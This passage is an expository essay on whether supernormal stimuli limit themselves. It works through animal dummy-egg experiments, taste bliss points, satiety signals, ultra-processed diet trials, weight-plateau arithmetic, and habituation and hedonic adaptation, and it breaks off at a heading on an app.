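# Natural limits on superstimulus escalation: satiation, habituation and finite attention

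## The claim that escalation limits itself

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one it imitates. Ethologists developed the idea by studying birds and fish in the first half of the twentieth century. Psychologists and essayists later applied it to people's responses to products such as sweets, pornography, video games and social media feeds. Manufacturers can keep improving these products, and some writers expect this to end badly. Sceptics reply that the process limits itself, because people get full or bored, run out of time and learn from experience.

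### A gull and an oversized egg

A herring gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will roll it back in and sit on it. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen (1948) argued that an animal's innate responses depend on a few features of an object, which he called sign stimuli, and never on the whole object. Male sticklebacks, for instance, attacked crude models with a red underside far harder than lifelike ones without the red. A nesting gull responds to roundness. Blue, yellow, black and white dummy eggs worked equally well, but red ones did not, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest.

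Size also mattered. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling and swapped them for real ones. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds cared little about colour or spots and ignored flat dummies, but they tried hard to retrieve a big dummy with rounded corners. Baerends and his group spent twelve breeding seasons on such work between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999) in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, and refined the method by offering birds pairs of dummies and recording which one they chose. Other species behave similarly. A Macmillan biology textbook describes a goose that responds more strongly to a soccer ball than to a normal egg.

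Work on a fish that lives in empty snail shells helps explain why evolution would leave a bird so easy to fool. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, researchers offered the fish printed replicas, the most extreme of them three standard deviations beyond the average shell. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference: the more exaggerated the shell, the more the fish favoured it. According to the researchers, such a preference can evolve when the benefit of choosing something slightly exaggerated outweighs the harm of choosing something too exaggerated. Extreme shells are rare in nature, so a fish is seldom harmed by preferring them. The same reasoning would apply to a gull, which never meets an egg the size of a football. If it also applies to people, some human responses may have no upper bound within the range that a manufacturer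 can reach. The fish experiment did not test such extreme exaggeration, since even its largest replicas were shells that a fish might conceivably find.

An exaggerated signal does not always get a stronger response. Cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests, and the loud begging of a cuckoo chick makes some foster parents bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which researchers played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows, an uncommon host. The parents did not feed their young more often, and the males fed them less.

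Escalation occurs when many makers compete and their products become steadily better at triggering evolved responses, whereas a gull with a plaster egg faces one dummy from one experimenter. Tinbergen's work suggests why escalation can continue for a long time. Most of the responses he studied were graded, and the effects of different features added up. Male grayling butterflies chased a pale, gliding model less often than a dark, fluttering one, and painting the pale model dark improved it about as much as making it flutter. A maker who has exhausted one way of strengthening a stimulus can therefore try another.

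Escalation does harm through overshoot, which is consumption driven past the point where more of it benefits the consumer. Escalation can perhaps occur without overshoot, as when a better novel keeps a reader up for an extra hour that the reader is glad of the next day.

### The sceptical argument

Put as premises, the sceptic's case runs like this:

1. Responses fade or saturate. Desire for a food falls while a person is eating it (satiation), and a stimulus that someone meets again and again moves them less (habituation).
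2. Hours are finite. A day has twenty-four, and every product must share them with sleep, work and the care of other people.
3. People learn. Those whom a product has hurt, or who have seen it hurt others, cut back or give it up.
4. So overshoot stops before it does serious harm.

The argument is persuasive largely because its premises support one another. A game studio that prevents boredom by adding new levels is still limited by the player's free time, and a player with a free evening may still hold back because of how last week's play went. Each premise is also hard to deny on its own. The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, because fading interest, limited time and learning show only that consumption must stop somewhere, while the conclusion is about where it stops.

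The economist Tyler Cowen made a confident version of the claim in *New data on social media*, a blog post of October 2025. He wrote that he had described social media on a podcast as a problem that, in time, "largely would solve itself". He was commenting on a Financial Times analysis showing that time on social platforms had fallen since 2022, most of all among the young people who had used them most. He also pointed to falling rates of depression among young adults. The post does not set out a mechanism, but one possibility is that people take up a new product before they know what it does to them, the heaviest users find out first, and use then falls without a ban. Cowen hedged his claim with "in time" and "largely", and he wondered whether the study had the right definition of social media.

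A more careful defence of learning appears in the comments on *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and takes the opposite side. One commenter observed that people who know candy bars tempt them can choose to work where there is no candy machine. The commenter added that economists who model such situations keep finding that giving people means of self-control is enough, unless those people underestimate how weak they are. Another reader had never bought *World of Warcraft*, an online game known for absorbing its players, for fear of addiction. If enough potential addicts behave that way, a game that is too addictive loses sales, and its makers have a reason to hold back.

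Other readers objected to the word "unless". Supermarkets put sweets beside the checkout, where nobody can avoid them, and addiction treatment usually begins with getting patients to admit that they underestimated the problem. The reader who avoided *World of Warcraft* knew their own weakness in advance. How much sellers lose by overshooting depends on how many buyers have that knowledge, and the people most at risk may be the ones who lack it.

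### Three writers who expect no early stop

In the essay, Yudkowsky considers a limit like the sceptic's and rejects it because studios compete. The argument for the limit is that players of a subscription game must be able to pay for it, so a studio should not want them to lose their jobs. There ought then to be a sweet spot of addictiveness at which most players have fun and only an unlucky few come to harm. Yudkowsky replies that if a studio can take half of a rival's customers by making its game 5% more addictive (the figures are illustrative), it will do so, and the rival must follow. Each studio might prefer that all of them stop at the sweet spot, but one that stopped alone would lose customers.

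Yudkowsky's other example is the candy bar, which holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate and matches their taste buds better than any food they knew. People can't taste whether food is healthy, so the market has less incentive to make it healthy than to make it tasty. The pleasure comes at once and the damage comes years later, which makes it hard to learn from the damage. Yudkowsky argues that willpower evolved to resist ancestral temptations and that resisting drains a limited store of mental energy. Psychologists took the idea of a limited store seriously in 2007, but large attempts to replicate it have since found little or no effect. A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which refusing takes some effort and stronger temptations take more.

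In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, points out that animals meet such stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, whereas humans build their own. *Playing on our instincts*, a 2010 Harvard Gazette article about her book, adds that a laboratory animal that escapes goes back to natural stimuli and natural responses, but people live inside the artificial world they have made and have nowhere to escape to. This is a serious objection to the claim that escalation limits itself, because much self-correction consists of walking away from the stimulus.

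Barrett thinks that a large brain lets people recognise these triggers and override them, so she accepts the premise that people learn. But she does not treat learning as automatic, because it begins with understanding what is going on. She also wants government regulation where public health is at stake.

How far the animal experiments support her is open to dispute. Tinbergen restricted his conclusions to innate behaviour and held that learned responses depend on a much richer set of cues. He cited an experiment on a cichlid fish in which males raised in isolation would court a silvery ball, while males raised among their own kind courted only live females, however good the dummy. Experience did not make the males more selective in fighting, and normal males still attacked very crude imitations of a rival. If people are at all like this, learning will protect them from some supernormal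 stimuli but not others, and no one can work out which in advance from a general argument.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, takes the bleakest view of the restraints. In *The age of superstimuli*, a 2018 blog post, he writes that social norms against excess have withered, leaving self-control and, sometimes, regulation. He expects technology to make both easier to get around. Governments have struggled to ban addictive substances, and he thinks banning addictive algorithms will be nearly impossible. The post offers examples and a prediction but no measurements. Sceptics still have to answer its argument that designers can improve a product every year, while consumers' self-control does not improve nearly as fast.

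Ngo also writes that such trends will get much worse before they get better. His view is closer to Cowen's than it looks, because both allow that things may eventually improve. They disagree about what happens in the meantime, and the phrase "in time" could mean a short period or a very long one.

### Internal and external limits

Ngo's two restraints, self-control and regulation, correspond to internal and external limits. Internal limits come from the consumer, through satiation, habituation, learning or lack of time, while external limits come from law, tax, medicine or social norms. The distinction matters for interpreting historical cases because the sceptic's argument is about internal limits. If people drink less after a government taxes spirits, that is no evidence that escalation limits itself.

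Self-control is sometimes hard to separate from outside restraint. Someone who takes a job in an office without a candy machine is using their surroundings to control themselves. A norm against phones at the dinner table may start as something a few families learn and end as a rule that a child has no say in. A useful test is whether the limit would have worked on a person whom nobody else was restraining.

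### What a limit bounds, and when

A limit on escalation may apply to three different things. It may cap the strength of a single response, meaning how strongly a stimulus can attract at a given moment. It may cap the amount consumed, in calories or hours. Or it may cap the share of consumption that goes to the artificial thing rather than to what it imitates.

A limit on the total amount of a behavior does not limit the share that goes to a superstimulus. A gull's body can cover only so many eggs, but that did nothing for the real eggs that Baerends had replaced with dummies. Similarly, a limit on a person's total hours of entertainment allows any mixture within those hours, and some worries are entirely about the mixture. For example, the argument that AI-made culture could gradually disempower people concerns who makes the culture and to what end. The data that Cowen quoted also suggest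 that total time can fall while what remains gets worse. Since 2014, the shares of users who went to social platforms to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet people had fallen by more than a quarter, while reflexive opening of the apps to fill spare time had risen.

Let *h* be the hours a week that someone gives to a product, and *h\** the point past which another hour no longer serves them. Overshoot is the amount by which *h* exceeds *h\**. An internal limit sets a maximum, *L*, on *h*. Some such maximum must exist, since a week has only 168 hours, but the sceptic's argument requires *L* to be at or close to *h\**. If *L* is well above *h\**, escalation can push people far into overshoot before the limit stops them. Learning also takes time, so a person who eventually cuts back to *h\** has still spent months or years above it.

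The test for each proposed limit is whether it takes effect before harm begins or only afterwards. Another example from birds, this one not involving preference, comes from *Reduced chick performance makes supernormal clutches maladaptive in a shorebird*. Researchers added one egg to the clutches of ringed plovers, small shorebirds that seem able to keep only so many eggs warm. The parents kept incubating, but the eggs took longer to hatch, and the chicks did worse in size, growth and survival. These losses outweighed the gain from the extra egg, so the limit on the parents' capacity took effect through harm to the chicks.

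Yudkowsky's essay opens with human cases, at least three people who died after playing online games for days without rest. Exhaustion did limit their playing. He grants that such deaths were exceptional, and they are weak evidence about ordinary players, most of whom stop to eat. For ordinary players, the gap between *h\** and *L* has to be measured, and it may well differ between products.

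## Response ceilings and satiety signals

Biology may limit both the strength of a response and the amount consumed. A stimulus may stop becoming more attractive, or even become less attractive, once it is exaggerated enough, and the body has signals that end a meal however good the food is. Most of the careful measurements concern eating, with some older work on colours, sounds and animal signals.

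### Rising curves and peaked curves

An animal that responds to one stimulus also responds to others like it. Psychologists study this by varying one property, such as the colour of a light or the loudness of a noise, and plotting how strongly the animal responds at each value. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed such curves for insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, and found two main shapes. When a change redistributes stimulation across the sense organs without changing the total, as a change of colour does, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and never rises much above it. When a change makes the stimulation more intense, the response often keeps climbing, and some unfamiliar stimuli get a much stronger response than the familiar one. A manufacturer should therefore gain more by making a product louder,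 brighter or bigger than by changing its hue.

Some response curves that seem to rise without limit may have a peak beyond the range tested. In one experiment, researchers trained pigeons to respond to a light of one brightness and not to another, then tested them on other brightnesses. Of six birds tested on only three values beyond the rewarded one, two responded most to the most extreme light. Another six birds saw a wider range, and all of them responded most to a brightness short of the most extreme. The fish that preferred exaggerated shells may also have a peak beyond the range tested.

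Even a curve with a peak can favour an exaggeration, because of an effect called peak shift. Pigeons that earn food by pecking at a yellow-green light, and earn nothing at a slightly yellower one, later peck most at a light that is a little greener than the one that fed them. The usual explanation is that training builds a hill of responding around the rewarded stimulus and a pit around the unrewarded one, and behaviour follows the sum of the two. Let *x* be the distance from the rewarded stimulus, measured in widths of the hill, and put the unrewarded stimulus at *x* = 1 with a pit half as deep as the hill is high:

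response = exp(−*x*²/2) − ½ exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2)

At *x* = 0 the hill is level, but the pit lowers the total more towards one side, so the response rises in the other direction. It peaks near *x* = −0.3, where it is about 6% higher than at the stimulus that brought the food. Further out, the hill fades and the response falls. On this account, a maker can get only a small gain from peak shift.

Human responses may not stop rising at the same point. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018), people who have learned to tell two such stimuli apart usually respond more strongly the further a new stimulus lies in the rewarded direction. They seem to have learned a rule such as "the greener one", and responses based on such a rule have no peak.

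Ghirlanda and Enquist also found no difference in principle between peak shift, which psychologists mostly study in trained animals, and the supernormal responses that ethologists study in untrained ones. The curves look alike for learned and inherited responses, which gives little support to the hope, raised by Tinbergen's work, that learned tastes are less vulnerable to exaggeration.

### The bliss point, and why it leaves room

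Sweetness is the standard example of a stimulus whose appeal to people has a peak. When volunteers taste a series of increasingly sugary drinks, their ratings of pleasantness rise, level off and then fall. The food industry calls the peak the bliss point, a term associated mainly with Howard Moskowitz, an American psychologist who advised food companies on how to find it. For sugar in water, the average peak often lies near ten grams per hundred millilitres, roughly the strength of an ordinary cola. Tasters vary a good deal, with some liking each sweeter drink more than the one before and others starting to dislike the series early on.

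This is a real ceiling, and it works without any law. A company that sweetens its cola beyond the peak loses customers to one that does not. But the peak marks the sweetness that people like best, and nothing ties it to the amount of sugar that is good for them. Nor does it cover the other qualities of a food. A drink at its ideal sweetness can still become colder, fizzier, more fragrant or more strongly caffeinated, and a snack has fat, salt and crunch as well. If such effects add up, as they did in Tinbergen's models, and four qualities each lift a food's appeal by at most a quarter over a plain version, a maker who has exhausted one of them has used only a quarter of the available gain. (The numbers are only for illustration, and some qualities surely interfere with each other.)

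Animal signals seem to have grown piecemeal. Many birds combine patches of colour with crests, long tail feathers and songs of many parts, and some perform these in long sequences. Biologists have looked for a separate message in each component. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, found little evidence of such messages and think each part more likely appeared because it made the whole display more effective.

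### What holds signals back

Enquist and colleagues also modelled why animals do not resist such displays. In their Game of Presence, an actor, such as a courting male, is either present or absent, and a reactor, such as the female, decides how much effort *x* to invest. The actor's payoff is *x*, so he always benefits from more effort. Hers is *x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 0.5. If he can coax her from 0.5 to 0.6, he gains 0.1 and she loses only 0.01, because her loss is the square of the distance from her best point. A small overshoot therefore harms the reactor much less than it benefits the actor, and the same may be true when a biscuit tempts someone to eat slightly too much.

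In the simulations, populations of 100 actors and 100 reactors evolved for 15,000 generations. Effort stayed at 0.5 when actors had only one possible appearance. It never settled when they had two or more, and actors drew more effort from reactors the more appearances they had to choose from. Reactors became less sensitive to common appearances, but their responses to unused ones drifted at random. As a result, there was usually some unused appearance that would get an excessive response, and mutation eventually produced an actor with it.

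Penalties and the reactors' continuing adaptation both restrained the actors. When half the appearances carried a penalty, the actors manipulated the reactors somewhat less, though they still used the penalized appearances a great deal. When the researchers froze the reactors' evolution, the actors became better at manipulating them, and when they froze the actors instead, the reactors returned to the optimum. An experiment on fruit flies had a similar result. After males evolved for 30 to 40 generations while the experimenter prevented the females from evolving, the males were better at winning matings and the females they met died at higher rates.

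Modern consumers look more like the frozen females. Enquist and colleagues point out that artists and advertisers invent new ways to stimulate the senses within a single lifetime, much too fast for people to evolve any defence. They do expect consumers to become less responsive to a particular advertisement. It is less clear whether more sophisticated receivers are harder to exploit. Reactors with a more realistic artificial nervous system, which treated similar stimuli alike, were harder to exploit than reactors that looked up a stored response, but giving them more receptors made them easier to exploit.

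These findings apply to people only with caution. Tinbergen's generation tied the superstimulus to a theory of innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns. Ethologists have since dropped most of that theory, though popular writers still use the term. Human tastes also come partly from culture, unlike a gull's response to an egg. Even the candy bar, the usual example, may be a poor one. People may overeat sweet and fatty food because of how their appetite is regulated, not because they prefer an exaggerated stimulus. If so, a ceiling on how good food can taste would do little to limit how much people eat, which would depend instead on the signals that end a meal.

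### How a meal ends

Food stretches the stomach wall, and nerves signal this to the brain. The stretch depends mostly on the food's volume and hardly at all on its calories. As nutrients enter the intestine, cells there release hormones, including PYY and GLP-1, that act mainly on the hindbrain and reduce appetite. Ghrelin, another hormone, has the opposite effect. The stomach makes more of it the longer a person goes without food, and people eat more after an injection of it. The consensus statement *Energy balance and its components* (Hall, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2012) describes ghrelin as the only known gut hormone that increases appetite.

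Compensation continues after the meal, so someone who eats a large lunch tends to eat less at dinner, but not by enough to cancel the difference. The calories people eat and burn hardly match from day to day, and balance only when averaged over several weeks. The panel also warned that liking or wanting a food can lead people to eat when they already feel full.

Appetite also fades for one food at a time. Around 1980, the nutrition scientist Barbara Rolls and her colleagues asked people to rate several foods, eat one until they had had enough, and then rate them all again. Ratings dropped sharply for the food they had eaten and much less for the others. Rolls called this effect sensory-specific satiety. It explains why someone who can't eat any more roast can still eat pudding, and it probably helped our ancestors eat a mixed diet. Part of feeling full is therefore being tired of a flavour,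 which a new flavour relieves.

Each of these signals has a weakness that a food manufacturer can exploit, intentionally or not. Dense food delivers its calories before the stomach has stretched much. Soft food goes down quickly, so a person can eat a lot before the gut hormones take effect. Drinks have little effect on fullness. Variety revives an appetite that a single flavour would have satisfied. In a study by Rolls and her colleagues, people offered sandwiches with four different fillings ate about a third more than people offered only one filling.

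### The ultra-processed diet trials

The best-known test of how far modern food gets past satiety signals is an experiment at the US National Institutes of Health, reported in Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. Ten men and ten women stayed on a hospital ward for 28 days. In random order, they spent two weeks on a diet of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on a diet of unprocessed food. Each day the researchers served three meals plus snacks, about twice as much food as each person needed. They matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt as served, but let the volunteers eat as much or as little as they liked.

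The volunteers ate 508 more kilocalories a day (standard error 106) on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, not protein. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

Participants did not rate the ultra-processed food as significantly more pleasant, and their ratings of hunger and fullness were also about the same, once the researchers had adjusted for the calories eaten. This fits the suspicion that overeating has more to do with appetite control than with exaggerated taste. The ultra-processed meals seem to have led people to overeat by bypassing the signals that stop a meal.

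Several differences between the diets could explain the extra calories people ate on the ultra-processed one. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kilocalories per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06, so 600 kilocalories weighed about 310 grams on one diet and 570 on the other. The researchers had matched the diets' overall energy density by dissolving fibre in the drinks, but drinks do little for fullness. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kilocalories a minute, and earlier studies suggested that a 20% change in eating speed alters intake by 10 to 13%. After two weeks on the unprocessed diet, the volunteers had more PYY and less ghrelin in their blood than at the start. This is consistent with feeling satisfied on less food, but they had also lost weight, which complicates the comparison. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein.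 If people eat until they have had enough protein, that alone could explain up to about half of the extra calories.

The study was not designed to separate these causes. Some of its results also give sceptics grounds for doubt. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, or more than 300 over the two weeks, while intake on the unprocessed diet hardly changed. The gap between the diets was still 459 kilocalories a day in the final week. If it had kept closing at the same pace, it would have disappeared after five or six weeks, but a two-week experiment cannot show whether that would have happened. On the one day a week that volunteers spent in a sealed chamber, eating a separate menu, they ate almost exactly the same amount on both diets.

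Other researchers have reanalysed the same data and found more self-regulation in it. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* concludes that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals and do not simply eat by volume. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* focuses on the unprocessed diet and credits people who eat whole foods with a kind of nutritional intelligence. Neither paper disputes the 500-kilocalorie difference. If the second paper is right, the sceptic's internal limit exists and works on the foods that people evolved with, but processing disables it.

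A longer experiment, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), covered 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and usually got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. Each was to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, living at home and eating as much as they wanted. Both diets followed the government's nutritional advice. The volunteers lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. So ultra-processed food that meets the guidelines did not make these people gain weight, but the comparison is with their previous diets, which were presumably worse.

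By 2026 the evidence was still thin. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review from that year, covered feeding trials with about 10 to 55 participants that lasted two days to eight weeks. It found that the trials agreed in direction, with people eating more and weighing more on ultra-processed diets. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten*, also from 2026, cautions against inferring long-term weight from trials as short as Hall's. This matters because the sceptic's case is about outcomes after years.

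### The weight plateau

One limit acts over years and comes more from physics than from appetite. A heavier body burns more energy, so someone who starts eating a little more every day will gain weight only until the extra energy burned equals the extra energy eaten. For decades dieters and doctors used a simpler rule, that every extra 3,500 kilocalories adds a pound of body weight, under which the gain would never stop. Hall, Sacks and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*, replaced it with a model of how the body's energy use adapts.

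*Calories Purchased by Hospital Employees*, a study of food labels in a staff canteen, gives the rule of thumb that each lasting change of 24 kilocalories a day eventually changes body weight by one kilogram, with half the change after one year and 95% after three. Doctors usually quote the rule for weight loss, but it also applies to weight gain. With an extra 240 kilocalories a day, about one chocolate bar, body weight levels off ten kilograms higher.

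One can check this against the model's own parameters, which are in Hall, Sacks and Chandramohan's *Dynamic Mathematical Model of Body Weight Change in Adults* (2011), the appendix to the paper. Take a sedentary adult with 25 kg of body fat. The chocolate bar supplies about 1,000 kilojoules. Digesting it takes about a tenth of that, and a slight speeding up of the metabolism takes another 14%, which leaves about 760 kilojoules a day. Each kilogram gained, part fat and part lean tissue, raises the energy the body uses at rest by about 36 kilojoules a day and the cost of moving around by another 30. The gain stops when

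66 × (kilograms gained) = 760

which is at about 11.5 kg. Building a kilogram of this tissue takes roughly 31,000 kilojoules. Dividing by 66 gives a time constant of about 470 days, so the person gets halfway to the plateau in about eleven months and has covered 90% of the distance after three years. A more active person would stop sooner, since moving each extra kilogram would cost more. All of this is close to the rule of thumb.

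The rule itself is slightly rounded. A curve that closes half of the remaining distance every year gets 88% of the way in three years and not 95%. With that curve and a ten-kilogram plateau, the chocolate bar has these effects:

| Years of eating 240 kcal a day extra | Gain under the 3,500-calorie rule | Gain under the plateau model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 kg | 5 kg |
| 2 | 23 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 3 | 34 kg | 8.8 kg |
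| 5 | 57 kg | 9.7 kg |
| 10 | 114 kg | 10 kg |

The sceptic is right that the old rule is absurd, since nobody gains 114 kg from a daily chocolate bar. But weight levels off only after the person has gained most of the ten kilograms, and the plateau holds only as long as the daily surplus stays the same. If new products lead the same person to eat another 240 kilocalories a day, the plateau rises by about another ten kilograms. The plateau also doesn't depend on any signal of fullness. The person keeps eating the extra bar every day, and the weight stops rising only because the heavier body needs the extra energy to maintain itself. In terms of the earlier distinction, the internal limit *L* is well above *h\**.

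Someone living through the plateau might be overeating by too little to notice. By another calculation in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*, American adults who were gaining weight over the decades of rising obesity ate, on average, only about 30 kilojoules (7 kilocalories) a day more than they burned. Yet the intake needed to maintain their new, larger bodies had risen by about 900 kilojoules (215 kilocalories) a day, and their appetite had risen to match.

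A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from similar arithmetic. Westerterp, in *How are overall energy intake and expenditure related to obesity*, points out that a person who gains a whole kilogram in a year has matched intake to expenditure to within 0.6 to 0.8%. That is impressive accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether it defends a particular weight. Some think the body has a set point, a target weight that it works to restore, and others think weight merely settles wherever intake and expenditure happen to meet. The 2012 panel judged that the data could not decide between these views, or even rule out that both are partly right. Chow and Hall (2008), in *The Dynamics of Human Body Weight Change*, found that existing measurements are consistent with the body having either a single final weight under a fixed diet or an infinite number of possible ones. If there are many, a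 spell of overeating could leave someone heavier even after they return to their old diet.

### Rewards with no stop signal

Eating produces satiety signals that a manufacturer must overcome, but some rewards produce none. In the 1950s the psychologist James Olds, working at first with Peter Milner, put electrodes into the brains of rats and gave them a lever that delivered a small pulse of current. With the electrode in some parts of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, the rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, and some kept going for a day or more until they were exhausted, slept, and began again. With electrodes elsewhere they slowed down after a few hours, so the lack of satiation depended on where the current went. In later experiments, rats given a short period each day to press for either food or current sometimes chose the current and starved.

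Electrical brain stimulation bypasses the stomach and sense organs, so no satiety signal builds up to end the session. Fatigue is the remaining limit, as it was for the online gamers in Yudkowsky's essay.

Most media falls somewhere between food and electrical brain stimulation. A video does not stretch the stomach or release a hormone that makes the next video less attractive, and no one has found an equivalent of PYY for viewing. An evening of television ends because of the time, a need for sleep or a complaint from someone else in the room. In this respect media resembles electrical stimulation. But media reaches people through their eyes and ears, and they tire of it much as Rolls's volunteers tired of a particular food. Someone who has heard a song thirty times does not want to hear it again that day, but may well want to hear a different one.

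This makes media a difficult case for the sceptic. Moving from the roast to the pudding and then to the cheese renews an eater's appetite, but the eater will eventually stop because each course fills the stomach. Changing the subject renews a viewer's interest in the same way, but viewing has no equivalent of a full stomach. The only satiation left is the kind that variety removes, and a feed can change the subject every thirty seconds.

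## Habituation, hedonic adaptation and the demand for novelty

A viewer who sees the same clip repeatedly responds to it less, even without being satiated. Psychologists call this habituation and count it among the simplest kinds of learning, since even animals without a brain do it. Hedonic adaptation is slower and reduces the pleasure of lasting changes such as a pay rise. Writers disagree about whether these two processes stop escalation or drive it.

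### What habituation is

Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer (1966), in *Habituation*, drew up the list of properties that researchers still use. They worked on cats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that the brain played no part, and measured how strongly a hind leg pulled back from repeated mild shocks. Rankin and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, refined the list using evidence from many species. Four of the properties bear directly on media:

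- The response weakens as the stimulus repeats, usually quickly at first, and then levels off.
- It recovers, at least in part, if the stimulus stops for a while.
- The weakening is specific. A different stimulus still gets a response, though the more it resembles the old one, the weaker that response is.
- A strong stimulus of another kind can bring back the response to the original one, an effect called dishabituation.

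The last two separate habituation from fatigue. A cat whose leg muscles were worn out would not respond to a new stimulus either.

Habituation also deepens over repeated rounds, so someone who takes a break from a game and comes back may tire of it sooner the second time. This supports the sceptic's case. But weak stimuli lose their effect faster than strong ones, and a very intense stimulus may not lose its effect noticeably at all. This weakens the sceptic's case, because a superstimulus is by definition a strong trigger. In the habituation experiments, though, "intense" meant a stronger shock or a louder noise, and it is unclear whether an unusually attractive video counts as intense in the same sense.

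### One video ten times, or five videos twice

A simple model shows how much variety can do. Let *r* be a viewer's responsiveness to a video, with *r* = 1 for a video they have never seen. Each showing removes a fraction *d* of it, and in the interval before the next showing a fraction *c* of whatever is missing comes back:

showing: *r* → (1 − *d*) × *r*

interval: *r* → *r* + *c* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *d* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, both invented values. A viewer who watches one video ten times in a row has a response of 1 the first time. Responsiveness then drops to 0.7 and recovers to 0.76 before the second showing. The response is 0.63 at the third showing and 0.46 at the tenth. It never falls below about 0.45, because at that level each interval restores as much as each showing takes away. The ten responses add up to 5.8.

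If the viewer instead watches five unrelated videos in rotation, each twice, the response to each video has five intervals to recover. The missing 0.3 shrinks to 0.3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.1, so the second showing gets a response of 0.9. The total is 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, almost two-thirds more than for the single video.

Real videos are seldom unrelated. If each showing also lowers responsiveness to the other videos, by half as much as it lowers responsiveness to the one on screen, much of the benefit of rotation disappears:

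| What the viewer watches | Total response over ten showings | Response per showing in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| One video, repeated | 5.8 | 0.45 |
| Five videos, half alike, in rotation | 7.3 | 0.61 |
| A new video every time, all half alike | 7.4 | 0.63 |
| Five unrelated videos, in rotation | 9.5 | 0.87 |
| A new, unrelated video every time | 10 | 1 |

In this model, an endless supply of half-alike videos does barely better than five of them, and five unrelated videos easily beat both. How different the videos are matters much more than how many there are. The model leaves out the way habituation deepens over repeated rounds, which would eventually make a small rotation wear out.

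### Hedonic adaptation

In *Hedonic relativism and planning the good society* (1971), the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to. An improvement pleases them until they get used to it, and then they need another to feel the same pleasure. The phrase "hedonic treadmill" comes from this idea.

In a famous study, *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods who had won nothing, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and their neighbours at 3.8, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. The accident victims gave a much lower rating of 3.0, although popular accounts often claim that they were as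 happy as everyone else. The winners also got less pleasure than their neighbours from everyday things such as talking to a friend or hearing a joke (3.3 against 3.8). If superstimuli work like a lottery win, they also make ordinary pleasures less enjoyable.

Later research has weakened the treadmill theory. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, argued that most people's usual level of happiness is above neutral, differs between people and can shift. In a German survey that followed the same people for 17 years, about a quarter were significantly more or less satisfied with life at the end than at the start. People also adapt to some things much more than to others. Large studies of Swedish lottery winners have since found that a big prize raises life satisfaction for more than a decade.

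Habituation is specific to one stimulus and wears off after a few hours or days without it. A person can habituate to a song within an afternoon and love it again a month later. Hedonic adaptation follows a lasting change, such as a move to a larger house, and works partly through comparison and rising expectations. Because the change is lasting, the person gets no break from it that would renew the initial pleasure.

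In their 1999 review *Hedonic adaptation*, Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein distinguished two processes. In the first, the level that feels neutral shifts. Someone who buys a bigger television comes to see it as normal and the old one as poor, but would still enjoy an even bigger one. In the second, which they call desensitization, the response weakens at every level, so the bigger television stops pleasing its owner and an even bigger one would not please them much either. A maker can overcome a shift in the neutral level by making the product stronger, but stronger products lose their effect under desensitization.

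### Two opposite conclusions

Sceptics infer that a fading response caps what any one product can do. A game that thrills players in its first week bores them by its tenth, and they leave. A designer who wants to keep them is working against their habituation. Pessimists start from the same facts and conclude that boredom creates demand for the next product. In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), the psychologist Colin Martindale applied this reasoning to art. He argued that poets who repeat their predecessors bore their readers, so each generation has to be more surprising than the last, and he claimed to find this trend by counting words in centuries of French and English verse.

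The sceptic's version limits the response to one stimulus, while the pessimist's concerns its whole category, so the two predict different things when a product loses its appeal. If a fading response ends escalation, people who tire of a product should spend less time on the category and more on other things. If it drives escalation, hours in the category should hold steady or rise while products within it turn over quickly, and each successful new product should be stronger or stranger than the last. Returning to the older product after a break can also help to distinguish the cases. If people enjoy it as much as ever, they had only habituated to it, but if it now seems tame, their neutral level has moved and only something stronger will satisfy them.

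These tests need data on the same people over months, which app companies rarely publish. They also assume that people use a product less once they enjoy it less. That did not happen in a four-week trial of companion-like AI, where wanting persisted after liking had faded.

### The Sora app

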